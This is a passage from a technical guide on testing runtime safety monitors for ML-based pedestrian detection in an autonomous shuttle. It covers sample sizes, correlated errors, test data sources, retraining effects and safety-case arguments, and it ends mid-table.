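If the monitor misses one error, the developers need to test it on 947 errors in total to support the same 99.5%. If it misses two, they need about 1,260. They should decide before the test how many misses to allow, because extending the test after each miss until the results support 99.5% gives a bad monitor extra chances to pass.

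A good monitor can also fail the test. One with a true detection rate of 99.9% has only a 55% chance of detecting all 598 errors. To allow for this when planning tests of a perception system, Vaicenavicius and colleagues choose a sample large enough that a system better than its limit will pass at least 80% of the time.

They also estimate the chance of a failure per obstacle and the number of obstacles per kilometre from separate data. The shuttle's developers can similarly measure the detection rate on errors from any representative source and use road data only to estimate how often errors occur. That avoids most of the 6 million km, but the safety case then relies on two estimates. If each has a 5% chance of being too optimistic, the developers can be only 90% confident that neither is.

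Testing each sensor separately and multiplying the failure rates can also reduce the amount of testing needed, but the saving is smaller when failures are correlated. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) calculates that the full saving requires a correlation about as small as the failure probability itself. With three subsystems and correlations of only 0.01, the test still needs at least 1.5 billion images, or about 42,000 hours at ten images a second.

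### Why images from one encounter don't count separately

The 598 errors must be independent, and several images of the same missed person are not. If 598 images come from only 20 encounters, the developers have closer to 20 independent errors than 598. Twenty detected errors support a detection rate of only 86%.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain why software failures cluster. A program fails in some regions of its input space, and a vehicle's inputs change gradually, so inputs that enter such a region tend to stay there for a while. A failure can also corrupt the program's internal state and make the next failure more likely.

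They calculate how much confidence a test supports when the assessor isn't sure that the runs are independent. In some cases, a test with no failures gives less confidence than one with a few. This can happen because an unbroken run of successes is also what one would see if the runs were so alike that they amounted to a single test. They also find that unless assessors have a certain amount of confidence in a system before testing begins, even a long run of good results will eventually lower their confidence.

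The result of a test can depend on whether it counts single images or whole recordings. Patel and Jung tried both on KITTI and nuScenes, two public collections of driving recordings. They could show that some thresholds broke their limit in new conditions when they counted single images. But the images are not independent, so the analysis has to count whole recordings, and neither collection had enough of them to show that a detector met any of the target limits.

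Separate encounters may still be related. Encounters with fifty pedestrians in the same hailstorm provide little evidence of how the monitor performs in low sun, and 600 simulated encounters with the same pedestrian figure don't test how it performs with different people. For the shuttle, a sensible rule is to count each encounter once and check whether the misses cluster by day, place or test figure before treating the encounters as independent.

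### Where the errors can come from

Waiting for errors to occur naturally takes too long, so developers have to produce most of them on purpose. For each method of producing errors, developers need a separate argument that the results apply to the road.

| Source | Main advantage | What the developers must show |
|---|---|---|
| Fault injection | Thousands of errors at little cost | The monitor reacts to an artificial error as it would to a real one |
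| Corrupted images | The real detector makes the errors | The corruptions resemble conditions on the route |
| Simulation | Whole encounters, including their outcome | The detector and monitor fail on simulated images as they do on real ones |
| Staged tests | Real sensors and real brakes | The dummies look, move and reflect laser light like people |
| Recorded fleet data | Natural errors in natural proportions | The search for errors also finds those the monitor missed |

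**Fault injection** means deliberately putting errors into a working system. In *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems*, Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues replay recorded messages from a robot and change individual values. In one unmanned ground vehicle, they found 22 of 27 bugs only because they checked for violations of safety rules, such as speed limits, as well as for software crashes. The shuttle's testers should check whether the shuttle stops in time, not only whether an alarm appears in the log. Zizyte and colleagues note that UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires fault injection.

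The shuttle's developers could replay recorded drives and delete the camera detector's box around a person for three images. They could test the laser this way, because its measurements don't depend on whether the camera detector found the person. The method doesn't suit a monitor that reads the network's internal values, because the network did detect the person and those values look normal. Even for the laser, the test may overestimate how many misses it catches if most of the recordings come from dry days and most real misses happen in the rain.

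**Corrupted images** avoid the problem of artificial errors because the network itself fails. But the developers choose which corruptions to apply and how strongly. The runway experiment used as many images with severe noise as with mild fog, and these counts don't reflect how often pilots meet either condition. Developers can compare the corrupted images with photographs taken in real fog or through a dirty lens, and check that the detector fails on the same kinds of object in both.

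**Simulation** lets testers replay one scenario with different parts switched on. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a good way to do this for a vehicle that corrects its own perception errors. The vehicle was safe in all 54 scenarios when the simulator gave it perfect perception, so the rest of the system did not cause the later failures. With the real perception module, 45 scenarios became unsafe. Correction made 33 of them (73%) safe and caused no failures in the other nine. In the 12 remaining failures, the true state lay outside the range that the method had learned from data, which violated an assumption behind its safety proof. The 73% is an intervention success rate, and with only 45 cases the true value could plausibly be from about 59% to 84%.

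Ferreira and colleagues cite a comparison in which simulated drives revealed safety violations that tests on stored data had missed. They also warn that real roads present threats that a simulator doesn't. The shuttle's developers could measure this gap by rebuilding some recorded encounters in the simulator and comparing the errors in the two versions.

**Staged tests** on a closed track give the best evidence about the physical parts of the system, such as how well the laser detects dark clothing or how long the brakes take, but they are a slow way to collect detector errors. If the detector misses one dummy in 200, the developers need about 120,000 staged crossings to collect 598 errors. They can stage crossings in conditions where the detector is known to be weak, but then the results apply only to those conditions.

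**Recorded fleet data** contain real errors, most of them harmless. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, rate a missed object by how hard the vehicle would have to brake for it and a phantom object by how much speed the vehicle would lose. In two public driving datasets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. They recommend these ratings for finding errors worth studying, but not as a replacement for tests in which the vehicle reacts. A recording cannot show what would have happened after an alarm, because the vehicle's actions are already fixed.

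The greatest danger with fleet data is searching for errors only where the monitor raised an alarm. To save storage, an operator may keep only the images around each alarm. Every dangerous error in that archive is one the monitor detected, so the measured detection rate is 100% however many it missed. The shuttle's operator needs another way to find errors that doesn't depend on the alarms, such as labelling a random sample of drives or saving every case in which the laser and the camera disagree. Errors that both sensors miss will appear only in the random sample.

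The sources work best together. Developers can measure a detection rate dₖ for each kind of error k, using whichever source suits it. They can then use fleet data to estimate the share wₖ of dangerous errors that are of that kind. The overall detection rate is the sum of wₖ × dₖ over all kinds. Developers also need evidence for the shares, particularly for kinds of error so rare that they have not yet appeared in the fleet data.

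### Keeping tuning data out of the test

A monitor will do well on cases that were used to build it, so its developers need separate data for training it, choosing its threshold and testing it. Patel and Jung kept these three sets of data separate. They say that in their earlier study they chose the thresholds using all the images, which left none for testing.

Splitting the images at random isn't enough, because nearly identical images can end up in both the training and the test data. Dario and colleagues therefore split their data by runway. The shuttle always drives the same route, so its developers can't fully separate the two sets by location, but they can assign each day and each encounter entirely to one set. They should also keep test figures and simulated pedestrians out of the training data.

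Humblot-Renaux and colleagues criticise the common practice of choosing a new threshold for each test collection, because a deployed monitor has only one threshold. When they fixed a threshold using a separate collection, the detector that had missed half the unfamiliar images in one test missed only 17% of them, but it rejected 19.6% of familiar images. Both results are legitimate if the developers report the share of unfamiliar images missed together with the share of familiar images rejected.

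Data can also leak through repeated testing. Suppose a team builds ten versions of a monitor, each with a true detection rate of 99.5%, and gives each one a fresh test of 598 errors. Each version has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 40%. If the team reports only that version, the claimed 95% confidence is wrong. An independent tester who holds the final test set and records every attempt can prevent this.

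The layout of a test may also let a monitor score well without detecting any fault. If every fault starts late in the run, a risk score that drifts upwards over time will separate faulty moments from normal ones. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for monitors of learned controllers, checks for this drift by comparing normal and faulty runs at the same point in time. The shuttle's testers could avoid the problem by varying when and where each dummy steps out, and by including runs in which none does.

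### Reporting results by kind of error

The safety case needs a minimum detection rate for each kind of dangerous error, so the test report has to give results for each kind. The next table uses invented numbers to show how the shuttle's developers might do this. The last column allows for the size of each sample.

| Dangerous error | Encounters | Alarm in time | Alarm too late | No alarm | Detection rate supported with 95% confidence |
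|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed: unusual glare | 300 | 300 | 0 | 0 | 99.0% |
| Flickering: box drops out | 240 | 240 | 0 | 0 | 98.8% |
| Late: person steps out from behind a van | 60 | 57 | 2 | 1 | 87.6% |
| Missed: person lying on the road | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0% |

Pooling the results into one figure, 597 out of 630 or 94.8%, would hide these differences. The monitor needs more tests with people behind vans and probably needs to be faster, but more testing won't help with people lying on the road. Even in the two rows with no misses, 300 and 240 encounters are too few to show a detection rate of 99.5%.

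Results tables should give late alarms their own column because they can make up a large share of detections. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) tests an alarm that predicts when drivers will take over from an automated system. At a false-alarm rate of 2.3%, the alarm detected 102 of 308 takeovers, but only 61 of them at least a second in advance. The detection rate is therefore 33% if late alarms are included and 20% if they are not.

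False alarm rates also need a stated unit. At another threshold in the same study, the alarm went off in 5.3% of the short intervals without a takeover, but in 10% of the longer windows made up of such intervals. Readers can't tell from either figure how many false alarms a driver would get per hour. For the shuttle, the developers should report needless stops per hour of ordinary driving, at the same threshold they used to measure the detection rates.

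## Why the detection rate changes when the model changes

The monitor's detection rate measured with one version of the shuttle's pedestrian detector may be wrong for the next version, even if the monitor hasn't changed. Retraining changes which errors the detector makes, and the monitor catches some errors more easily than others.

### Fewer errors, but harder ones

As before, wₖ is the share of dangerous errors that are of kind k, dₖ is the detection rate for that kind, and

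detection rate = Σ wₖ dₖ.

The shares wₖ depend on the model, so retraining can change the sum even when every dₖ stays the same. Suppose testers run the shuttle through the same simulated encounters before and after retraining the detector. The monitor catches 95% of the easy errors, such as missing a person in the open, and 20% of the hard ones, such as missing someone who steps out from behind a van. The brakes work after every timely alarm.

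| | Easy errors | Hard errors | All errors | Unhandled errors | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 80 | 20 | 100 | 4 + 16 = 20 | 80% |
| After retraining | 10 | 25 | 35 | 0.5 + 20 = 20.5 | 41% |

The detector now makes about a third as many dangerous errors, yet the number that go unhandled has risen slightly. Developers who assumed that the monitor still misses 20% of dangerous errors would expect only seven to go unhandled.

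The detection rate can fall without the vehicle becoming more dangerous. With 10 easy errors and the original 20 hard ones, the rate would still drop to 45%, but only 16.5 errors would go unhandled. The harm in the example comes from at least five hard errors that the old detector didn't make.

Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, derived the general result for any component with a checker. On a given input, the checker either catches a particular wrong output or misses it, so its detection rate is an average over the wrong outputs that the component produces. In principle, a new version of the component could move that rate to anywhere between 0 and 100%. They consider the extremes unlikely, but point out that the rate has no meaning until someone specifies the component. The only improvement they can guarantee will help is one that corrects some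 errors without introducing new ones, which retraining a neural network does not ensure.

### Averages that ignore where the model fails

Testers can get the detection rate wrong even for a single version of the detector. Suppose the shuttle has 1,000 encounters in dry weather and 1,000 in rain. The detector makes 10 dangerous errors in dry weather, and the monitor catches 95% of them. The detector makes 90 in rain, and the monitor catches 55% of those. Averaging the two rates gives 75%, which predicts 25 unhandled errors. The true number is 41, because most of the errors happen in rain, where the monitor catches a smaller share of them.

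Popov and Strigini express the correction as a covariance:

P(unhandled error) = P(error) × (1 − average detection rate) − covariance.

The covariance is negative if the monitor does worse in situations where the model fails more often. Here it is −0.8%, so the probability of an unhandled error is 5% × 25% + 0.8% = 2.05%, or 41 in 2,000 encounters. Developers usually don't know the covariance's sign in advance, so an estimate that leaves it out may be too high or too low.

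Fault injection has a similar weakness, because it replaces the real model's errors with errors that the testers chose. Popov and Strigini accept the method for faults that radiation causes in computers, because stronger radiation of the same type and distribution produces the same faults more often. They know of no comparable argument for design faults. Deleting the shuttle detector's boxes is closer to injecting design faults.

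### The driving experiment

Terrosi and colleagues tested whether this effect could occur in practice. They trained a neural network to drive a car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. They saved the network at five stages of training. Their monitor used conventional software and a separate lidar sensor, which maps the surroundings with laser beams. It tracked objects over two consecutive scans and braked if the car came too close to one for its speed.

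The experiment used 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points, four traffic levels and four random seeds. The default traffic level had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the others doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both. Each controller first drove every scenario without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed the same actions with the monitor running, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. The monitor's success rate was the share of crashes it prevented.

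The next table shows the results. The last two columns are averages over the four traffic levels.

| Training stage | Monitor's success rate, default traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, default traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, average | Crashes per km with monitor, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.256 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.154 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.217 |
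| 4 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.206 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.174 |

Between the second and fifth stages, the controller became about 31% safer on its own, but the car with its monitor crashed 13% more often. Combining the new controller's crash rate with the old success rates would have given a prediction of 0.107 crashes per km, but the actual rate was 63% higher.

The effect was largest with twice the usual number of vehicles, where crashes fell by 26% without the monitor and rose by 18% with it. In default traffic, the rise was only from 0.120 to 0.125, which rounding in the published figures could explain. The car was also safer at the fifth stage than at the first, so training helped overall.

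Terrosi and colleagues suggest that the controller learned to handle the situations in which the monitor used to help, leaving those that were too hard for the monitor. That is plausible, but their tables don't break the crashes down by kind, so the experiment shows a lower success rate but not which crashes became harder to prevent.

The controllers were also far from roadworthy, as even the best one crashed about every 3.4 km in default traffic without the monitor. The study used one simulator and five snapshots from training, and the set-up didn't allow the monitor to cause a crash. On a real road, a controller might learn bold manoeuvres that it could complete safely but that trigger needless emergency braking. Terrosi and colleagues offer the experiment as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is. A safety case therefore can't simply assume that the old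 detection rate still applies.

### A robot arm with a fixed judge

A later experiment found the same drop in a monitor's success rate, but with a better outcome. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to place a cube in a tray. A vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images, classified each attempt as a success or a failure from a single picture. The researchers kept this model unchanged and didn't use its classifications for training, so the robot could not have learned to fool it.

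The study focuses on one type of failure, in which the arm is still holding the cube above the tray floor. The table compares the untrained robot with the trained one over 20 repetitions.

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Attempts that end with the arm still holding the cube | 15.9% | 1.8% |
| Share of these failures that the judge misses | 31.1% | 50.0% |
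| Missed failures, as a share of all attempts | 5.0% | 0.9% |

The judge became less effective, but the robot failed so much less often that missed failures still fell by more than 80%. Whether retraining makes the whole system worse depends on whether the judge's decline outweighs the drop in robot failures.

The experiment also shows that the mix of cases can change within a single kind of error. When the arm held the cube below the rim of the tray, the rim could hide the gap under the cube from the camera. These cases rose from 31% to 53% of the failures. The judge missed 86% of them before training and 90% after, while its miss rate for cubes held higher up went from 6% to 5%. Most of the drop in its detection rate therefore came from the larger share of cubes held below the rim. A test report with one row for "cube still in the gripper" would have hidden this, and the shuttle's row for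 people behind vans could have the same problem.

This was a single simulated task with a scripted controller, and the trained robot produced only 175 such failures. Part of the shift came from how the researchers fitted the controller's settings. When they refitted the settings to all attempts, not just the successful ones, the miss rate still rose to 41%.

### When developers can multiply failure probabilities

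Assessing the detector and monitor separately would save a lot of testing. Developers can always multiply the detector's error rate by the monitor's miss rate if they measured the miss rate on that detector's errors. Using the monitor's miss rate for people in general is riskier. Suppose a detector and a laser-based monitor each miss one person in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person once in a million encounters. If the monitor instead misses a tenth of the people the detector misses, both miss the same person once in 10,000 encounters.

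Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, advise against assuming that the two parts fail independently and recommend using experimental data on how their failures are correlated. Failures are usually correlated because some situations are hard for both parts.

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) identifies an exception. The work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was fault-free. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults. An assessor could therefore estimate the probability that it is imperfect, meaning that it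 has at least one design fault that could make it fail.

Let p_A be the probability that the complex system A fails when it has to act, and p_B the probability that the simple system B is imperfect. Then

P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B.

The proof has three steps:

1. Both systems can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect, because a perfect B never fails.
2. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
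3. B is either perfect or imperfect for all situations alike. If p_A and p_B are known, learning that B is imperfect gives no information about whether A will fail this time, so multiplying the two probabilities is valid.

The two systems may also share a flaw, such as a misunderstood requirement. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C for this, which gives a bound of C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B. With p_A at 1 in 1,000, p_B at 1 in 100 and C at 1 in 100,000, the bound is about 2 in 100,000. Improving either system can at most halve that figure, because shared flaws account for half of it.

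For a monitor that watches a system in continuous operation, the bound is

rate of undetected failures ≤ M + F × P,

where M is the rate of failures due to shared parts such as a common sensor, F is the failure rate of the system, and P is the probability that the monitor is imperfect. This is attractive for a model that changes often, because the product F × P doesn't depend on the mix of errors. If the shuttle's detector makes one dangerous error per 10,000 km and the monitor has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the product is one undetected error per million km. Retraining that halves the error rate also halves the product.

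### Objections to the possibly perfect monitor

The 1% means that the monitor has a 99% chance of missing no dangerous errors and a 1% chance of missing perhaps all of them, not that it misses 1% of them. If there is a flaw, all shuttles of the same design share it, so a large fleet doesn't average out the risk.

Estimating the probability of imperfection is also hard. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for well-analysed software, but concede that assessors have no experience with such estimates. Suitable evidence would include a formal specification, a proof that the software meets it, and tests without failures. A single test failure disproves the claim, and the developers then have to replace the monitor.

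Doubts about the complex system and the monitor may also be linked. If the complex system fails in testing, assessors may suspect that its developers misunderstood the requirements, and so lose confidence in the monitor too. Assessors can allow for this by multiplying the two claimed probabilities and adding their doubts about each claim. If they are 95% confident that p_A is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% confident of the same for p_B, they can be 85% confident that both systems fail together less than once in 100 million demands. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues make another refinement in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, replacing perfection with "quasi-perfection".

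The most serious objection for the shuttle is that perfection covers only the monitor's logic. Software that brakes whenever the laser finds an object within 13.5 m could be flawless and still miss a person lying on the road. Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that the match between a monitored property and the real danger varies from case to case, so developers have to measure it as a reliability, which again depends on the mix of errors the detector makes. The shuttle's developers could use the product F × P for software faults in the distance check, but they would still need to measure how often the laser misses the people the current detector misses.

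### What to retest after an update

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers must reassess the model and monitor together after every change to the ML component. They acknowledge that this takes much more work than assessing each separately. Other changes can also invalidate a previously measured detection rate.

| Change to the shuttle | What may no longer be true | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
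| Retrained detector | The number and mix of dangerous errors, and any thresholds based on the network's internal values or scores | Errors by kind, and every monitor on the new detector's errors |
| New tracking software | The limits that make an error dangerous | The list of errors, then everything in the first row |
| New monitor version or threshold | The detection rate for each kind of error, and the number of needless stops | The monitor on stored errors, on new ones and in ordinary driving |
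| More weight or weaker brakes | The stopping distance and the deadline for an alarm | Braking, and how many alarms now come too late |
| New route or timetable | The mix of encounters | The share of each kind of error |

*Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* gives an example of the fourth row.

A 2026 paper tests a shield, a monitor that overrides a learned controller's unsafe actions. Collisions occurred when the vehicle became heavier or its brakes weaker and nobody updated the shield. Updating the shield's braking model eliminated the collisions, but the shield then intervened more often when the brakes were weak. Developers therefore need to recheck for needless stops as well as collisions.

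Some monitors need retraining along with the model. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes one that checks a barrier certificate, a function meant to show that a controller keeps a system within safe limits. For one test system, the researchers had to retrain the controller and the certificate together.

After retraining the shuttle's detector, the developers can start by running the old and new versions on the same labelled recordings and sorting the dangerous errors into fixed, remaining and new ones. The laser's readings in those recordings don't depend on the detector, so the laser's results for the remaining errors still apply, and the new errors need the closest attention.

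Finding no new errors is weak evidence unless the recordings cover a long distance. The shuttle's accident target allows about one unhandled error per million km. To show with 95% confidence that new errors are rarer than that, the developers would need 3 million km of recordings without one. If they can show that the monitor catches at least 90% of any new errors, 300,000 km would be enough, but the new errors it misses might then use up the whole allowance.

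### What could justify testing less

The overall detection rate can't fall below the rate for the kind of error that the monitor handles worst. If the monitor catches at least 99.6% of every kind, the mix of errors doesn't matter, and the developers only have to show that the new detector doesn't make dangerous errors more often than the old one. Establishing the 99.6% rate requires testing the monitor on about 750 errors of each kind without a miss, or 7,500 for the shuttle's ten kinds. Each kind must also be narrow enough that it doesn't include a group of errors that are harder to catch than the rest. The shuttle doesn't qualify yet, because its monitor catches none of the errors involving people lying on the road.

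Past operation can sometimes replace part of the new testing. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, consider an assessor who has confidence φ that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, however safe the old one was. If the old version has a very long record without failures, the assessor's confidence that the new version fails on no more than a share p of trips approaches at least

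φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ],

where n is the number of trips that the new version has completed without failure, and ε is a stricter limit that the assessor already has some confidence both versions meet.

Suppose φ is 90%, p is 1 in 10,000 and ε is 1 in 100,000. Before any new trips, the formula gives 90%, so however long the old safe record is, it adds nothing beyond the assessor's confidence in the improvement. After about 8,300 new trips without failure, the formula gives 95%. A standard test that ignored the old record would need about 30,000 trips to reach 95%.

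The condition on φ is strict because, if the assessor is only 90% sure that the new version is safer in general, a longer safe record for the old version can eventually reduce confidence in the new one. Evidence that the old version was extremely safe makes it more likely that the new one is worse. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues give the example of adding an independent monitor that can stop the vehicle, which should leave only a subset of the old failures. Even this assumes that needless stops cause no new accidents.

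Retraining the detector is much harder to justify in this way. On its own, Terrosi and colleagues' fifth controller was safer than the second, but with the monitor it was less safe. The confidence φ must therefore refer to the whole vehicle, and better detector test scores are not enough to support it.

A staged release can limit the risk while evidence builds up. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, show how past safe operation can support moderate confidence in future safety before a vehicle is in extensive use. The shuttle's operator could first run the new detector in the background while the old one controls the vehicle, and check whether the monitor would have caught the new detector's errors. The operator could then use the new detector to control one shuttle, with an attendant on board, before updating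 the rest of the fleet.

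## Writing the monitoring argument in the safety case

A safety case needs an argument as well as a list of errors, a required detection rate and a set of test results. The developers must explain why those results mean that the shuttle will stop for people, and set out the reasoning so that a reviewer can find its weakest step.

### Two notations

Engineers usually draw the argument as a diagram in one of two notations. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), each claim is called a goal. The writer splits a goal into smaller goals until evidence, which GSN calls a solution, supports each of them (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*). A strategy explains the split, and other symbols mark context, assumptions, justifications and goals that still lack support. Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE) has only the three elements in its name.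 Bloomfield and colleagues use it with side claims, which state why the sub-claims together establish the claim above them. They often omit side claims from outlines to save space, but say that a real safety case needs them. Either notation can express the shuttle's argument.

### The deployment stage of AMLAS

AMLAS, the University of York's method for assuring ML components, has six stages. The first five cover the scope of the safety case, the requirements, the data, model training and model verification. Monitoring belongs to the sixth, deployment, when developers put the model into the vehicle.

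*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) requires an erroneous behaviour log at this stage. Developers use internal tests and verification to predict which wrong outputs the model will produce and what they will look like, then add what they learn from testing the complete system. The log also records wrong inputs, for example from sensor noise or an attack. For the shuttle, an entry could give the kind of error, the conditions in which it occurs, how many images it lasts for and which monitor is responsible for detecting it.

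The log feeds into an argument that the component will stay safe in operation. The guidance numbers its main claims:

- **G6.6:** The design of the system tolerates the predicted errors, so they do not violate a safety requirement.
- **G6.8**, in support of G6.6: The system monitors these errors well enough to identify the dangerous ones.
- **G6.9**, also in support of G6.6: The system responds acceptably when monitoring reveals an error.
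- **G6.7:** The behaviour observed in operation continues to satisfy the safety requirements.

For the shuttle, the measured detection rates support G6.8, and the brake tests support G6.9.

G6.8 is too strong as worded, because it requires monitoring to identify "any behaviour that could result in violation of a safety requirement". That means a detection rate of 100%, which no test can demonstrate. The developers have to replace it with a required detection rate, a deadline and a limit on false alarms. The guidance doesn't specify any of these. This is partly deliberate, because AMLAS takes the acceptable level of risk as an input from the safety analysis of the whole system.

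G6.6 covers only errors that someone has predicted. Hawkins and colleagues require a justification that the predictions are sufficient, but they do not specify how complete the log has to be.

One of their examples shows how easily an argument for tolerance can go wrong. A pedestrian detector can't reach its required accuracy of 80% on every image, so the system uses the majority result from several consecutive images. As with the runway signs in Pai's system, this helps much less if a detector that misses a person in one image keeps missing them in the next.

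G6.7 is the largest gap. Hawkins and colleagues say that a complete safety case would need argument and evidence for it, but they develop neither and refer readers to York's *Body of Knowledge*. A developer who copies the pattern unchanged therefore has no argument that the system remains safe after release.

The 2025 version by Paterson and colleagues reorganises this stage. It replaces the erroneous behaviour log with a log of deployment assumptions, such as the hardware and the inputs the model is likely to receive. G6.6 is now only the claim that the component passes its integration tests. A new G6.4 is the claim that a through-life process will acceptably manage any violated assumptions. A safety case that cites G6.6 therefore has to name the version.

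Paterson and colleagues still call for online monitoring with a way to recover, but their new diagram has no separate claim that the monitor detects errors or that the response is safe. They suggest the assumptions log as evidence that the monitoring requirements are complete and correct. A log can show what a monitor has to watch, but not how often the monitor succeeds. The shuttle's developers would do better to keep the 2021 claims about detection and response and add the assumptions log.

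The assumption that the deployed network matches the trained one matters particularly for monitors that read the network's internal values. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a model that must run on a small computer, which stores the weights less precisely than the training computer did. They rerun the verification on the new hardware. A box monitor would also need to be verified again there, because its limits come from the original network's internal values.

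### Sensor, guards and recovery

The templates by Bloomfield and colleagues deal with monitors more directly. In their example, the ML component is a sensor, such as a pedestrian detector, and the argument has three sub-claims:

- The sensor has the required property, for example that it finds people within a given distance.
- The guards, which are the checks that make up the monitor, detect when the system is about to leave the region in which it is safe.
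- The recovery functions bring the system back into that region.

The side claim joining them is that the sensor, guards and recovery functions together give the system the property it needs. Bloomfield and colleagues allow ML only in the sensor, because the argument requires more confidence in the guards than in the component they check.

**Environment guards** check the surroundings and the inputs. The shuttle's light sensor is a simple one. For subtler changes, developers can train a network to output a confidence value c, between 0 and 1, along with its prediction P. During training, they score the network on the blend

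cP + (1 − c)T,

where T is the right answer. If the network gives a person a score of 0.2 when the right answer is 1, a c of 0.5 raises the blended score to 0.6. A low c therefore reduces the loss on images the network gets wrong, and a penalty for low values keeps c high on the rest. In operation, a low c triggers the alarm. But c is not a probability, so the developers have to find a threshold by testing and must do so again after every change to the model.

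**Health guards** check the state of the model. One method, attribution-based confidence, makes many altered copies of an input, changing the features that most influence the output more often than the others. The confidence is the share of copies for which the model gives the same answer as for the original. The method needs no knowledge of the network's design. However, Bloomfield and colleagues warn against using it as an environment guard, because a model can give the same wrong answer to many similar unfamiliar inputs. For example, if the shuttle's detector misses a person lying on the road in the original image and in every altered copy, the method gives 100% confidence that the road is empty.

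**Behaviour guards**, such as the shuttle's laser check, check outputs against fixed limits. These limits are easier to define for the vehicle's actions than for a network's raw output. However, guards miss some signs of trouble. For example, if a tiny change in the image makes a network's output jump, the guard doesn't react as long as both outputs are within the limits.

The side claim is the hardest part to support. In one of the template's examples, two detection algorithms with separate cameras each find 85% of objects, and the resulting claim is that both miss a vehicle with a probability of 2%. The 2% comes from multiplying 15% by 15%, which is correct only if the misses are independent, so Bloomfield and colleagues list an analysis of independence as part of the evidence. The shuttle's developers also have to show that running the checks, confirming an alarm and braking all fit into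 the same time budget.

The templates show how little some evidence can support. One example uses reports that a person had to take over from an automated vehicle 110 times in 1.4 million miles. These reports, known as disengagement reports, support only the claim that the vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, with 95% confidence, whereas conventional vehicles in the US have about two.

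### Looking for defeaters

A defeater is a reason that, if true, would undermine a claim in the safety case. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two types. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, such as a recording in which the monitor missed someone whom, according to the safety case, it always detects. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim that may still be true. For example, a reviewer might discover that some test encounters had also been used to set the alarm threshold.

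Bloomfield and colleagues collected defeaters for the monitor template in workshops with experts from several countries. The next table lists those that matter most for the shuttle, with evidence that would counter each.

| Defeater | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| The sensor and the guard fail for the same reason | Counts of people whom the camera and the laser both missed in the same rain, glare or dirt |
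| The guard sometimes takes too long | The longest response measured on the shuttle's own computer under full load |
| The tests leave out situations that the guard must handle | A list of test encounters by kind of error and condition, compared with a random sample of drives |
| An overzealous guard makes the vehicle less safe | Needless stops per 1,000 km, at the threshold used in the detection tests |
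| The guard's confidence measure does not track real errors | Detection rates on errors that the detector actually made, measured by someone who did not build the guard |
| The software does not match the design | Verification against the specification, including any libraries from outside suppliers |
| The monitor is out of date because the sensor has changed | The detector's version number in every test report, and a rule on what to retest |

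Shared causes of failure deserve the most effort, because one of them can invalidate several other pieces of evidence at once. For example, detection tests in dry weather provide little evidence of how well detection works when heavy rain affects both sensors.

Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest ways to deal with each defeater. Developers can gather more evidence, simplify the design, narrow the claim or change the type of argument, for instance by claiming a measured reliability instead of perfect correctness. If tests show that a guard misses dangerous errors, the options in the template are to improve the guard or test it further to learn its limits. Further testing gives a better estimate of the miss rate without reducing it, so it helps only if the rate turns out to be acceptable.

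Some doubt will remain, and there is no established method for quantifying it. Bloomfield and colleagues call this "very much a research topic" and mostly rely on judging whether a defeater still matters. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) formalises an AMLAS-style argument for an object detector as a basis for computing confidence values over the safety case. *CUBICS* identifies two obstacles to using monitoring data to quantify confidence. Existing methods usually can't carry the data up through the parts of an argument, and it may be uncertain whether a given recording counts as "rain" or "night". For now, a reviewer will probably learn more from a written answer to each defeater than from a single confidence figure.

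### A compact argument for the shuttle

Suppose the developers have made the monitor respond faster to people who step out from behind vans, and have repeated their tests. The next table sets out their argument, which uses the same five claims as before. All the figures are invented.

| Part | Statement | Support |
|---|---|---|
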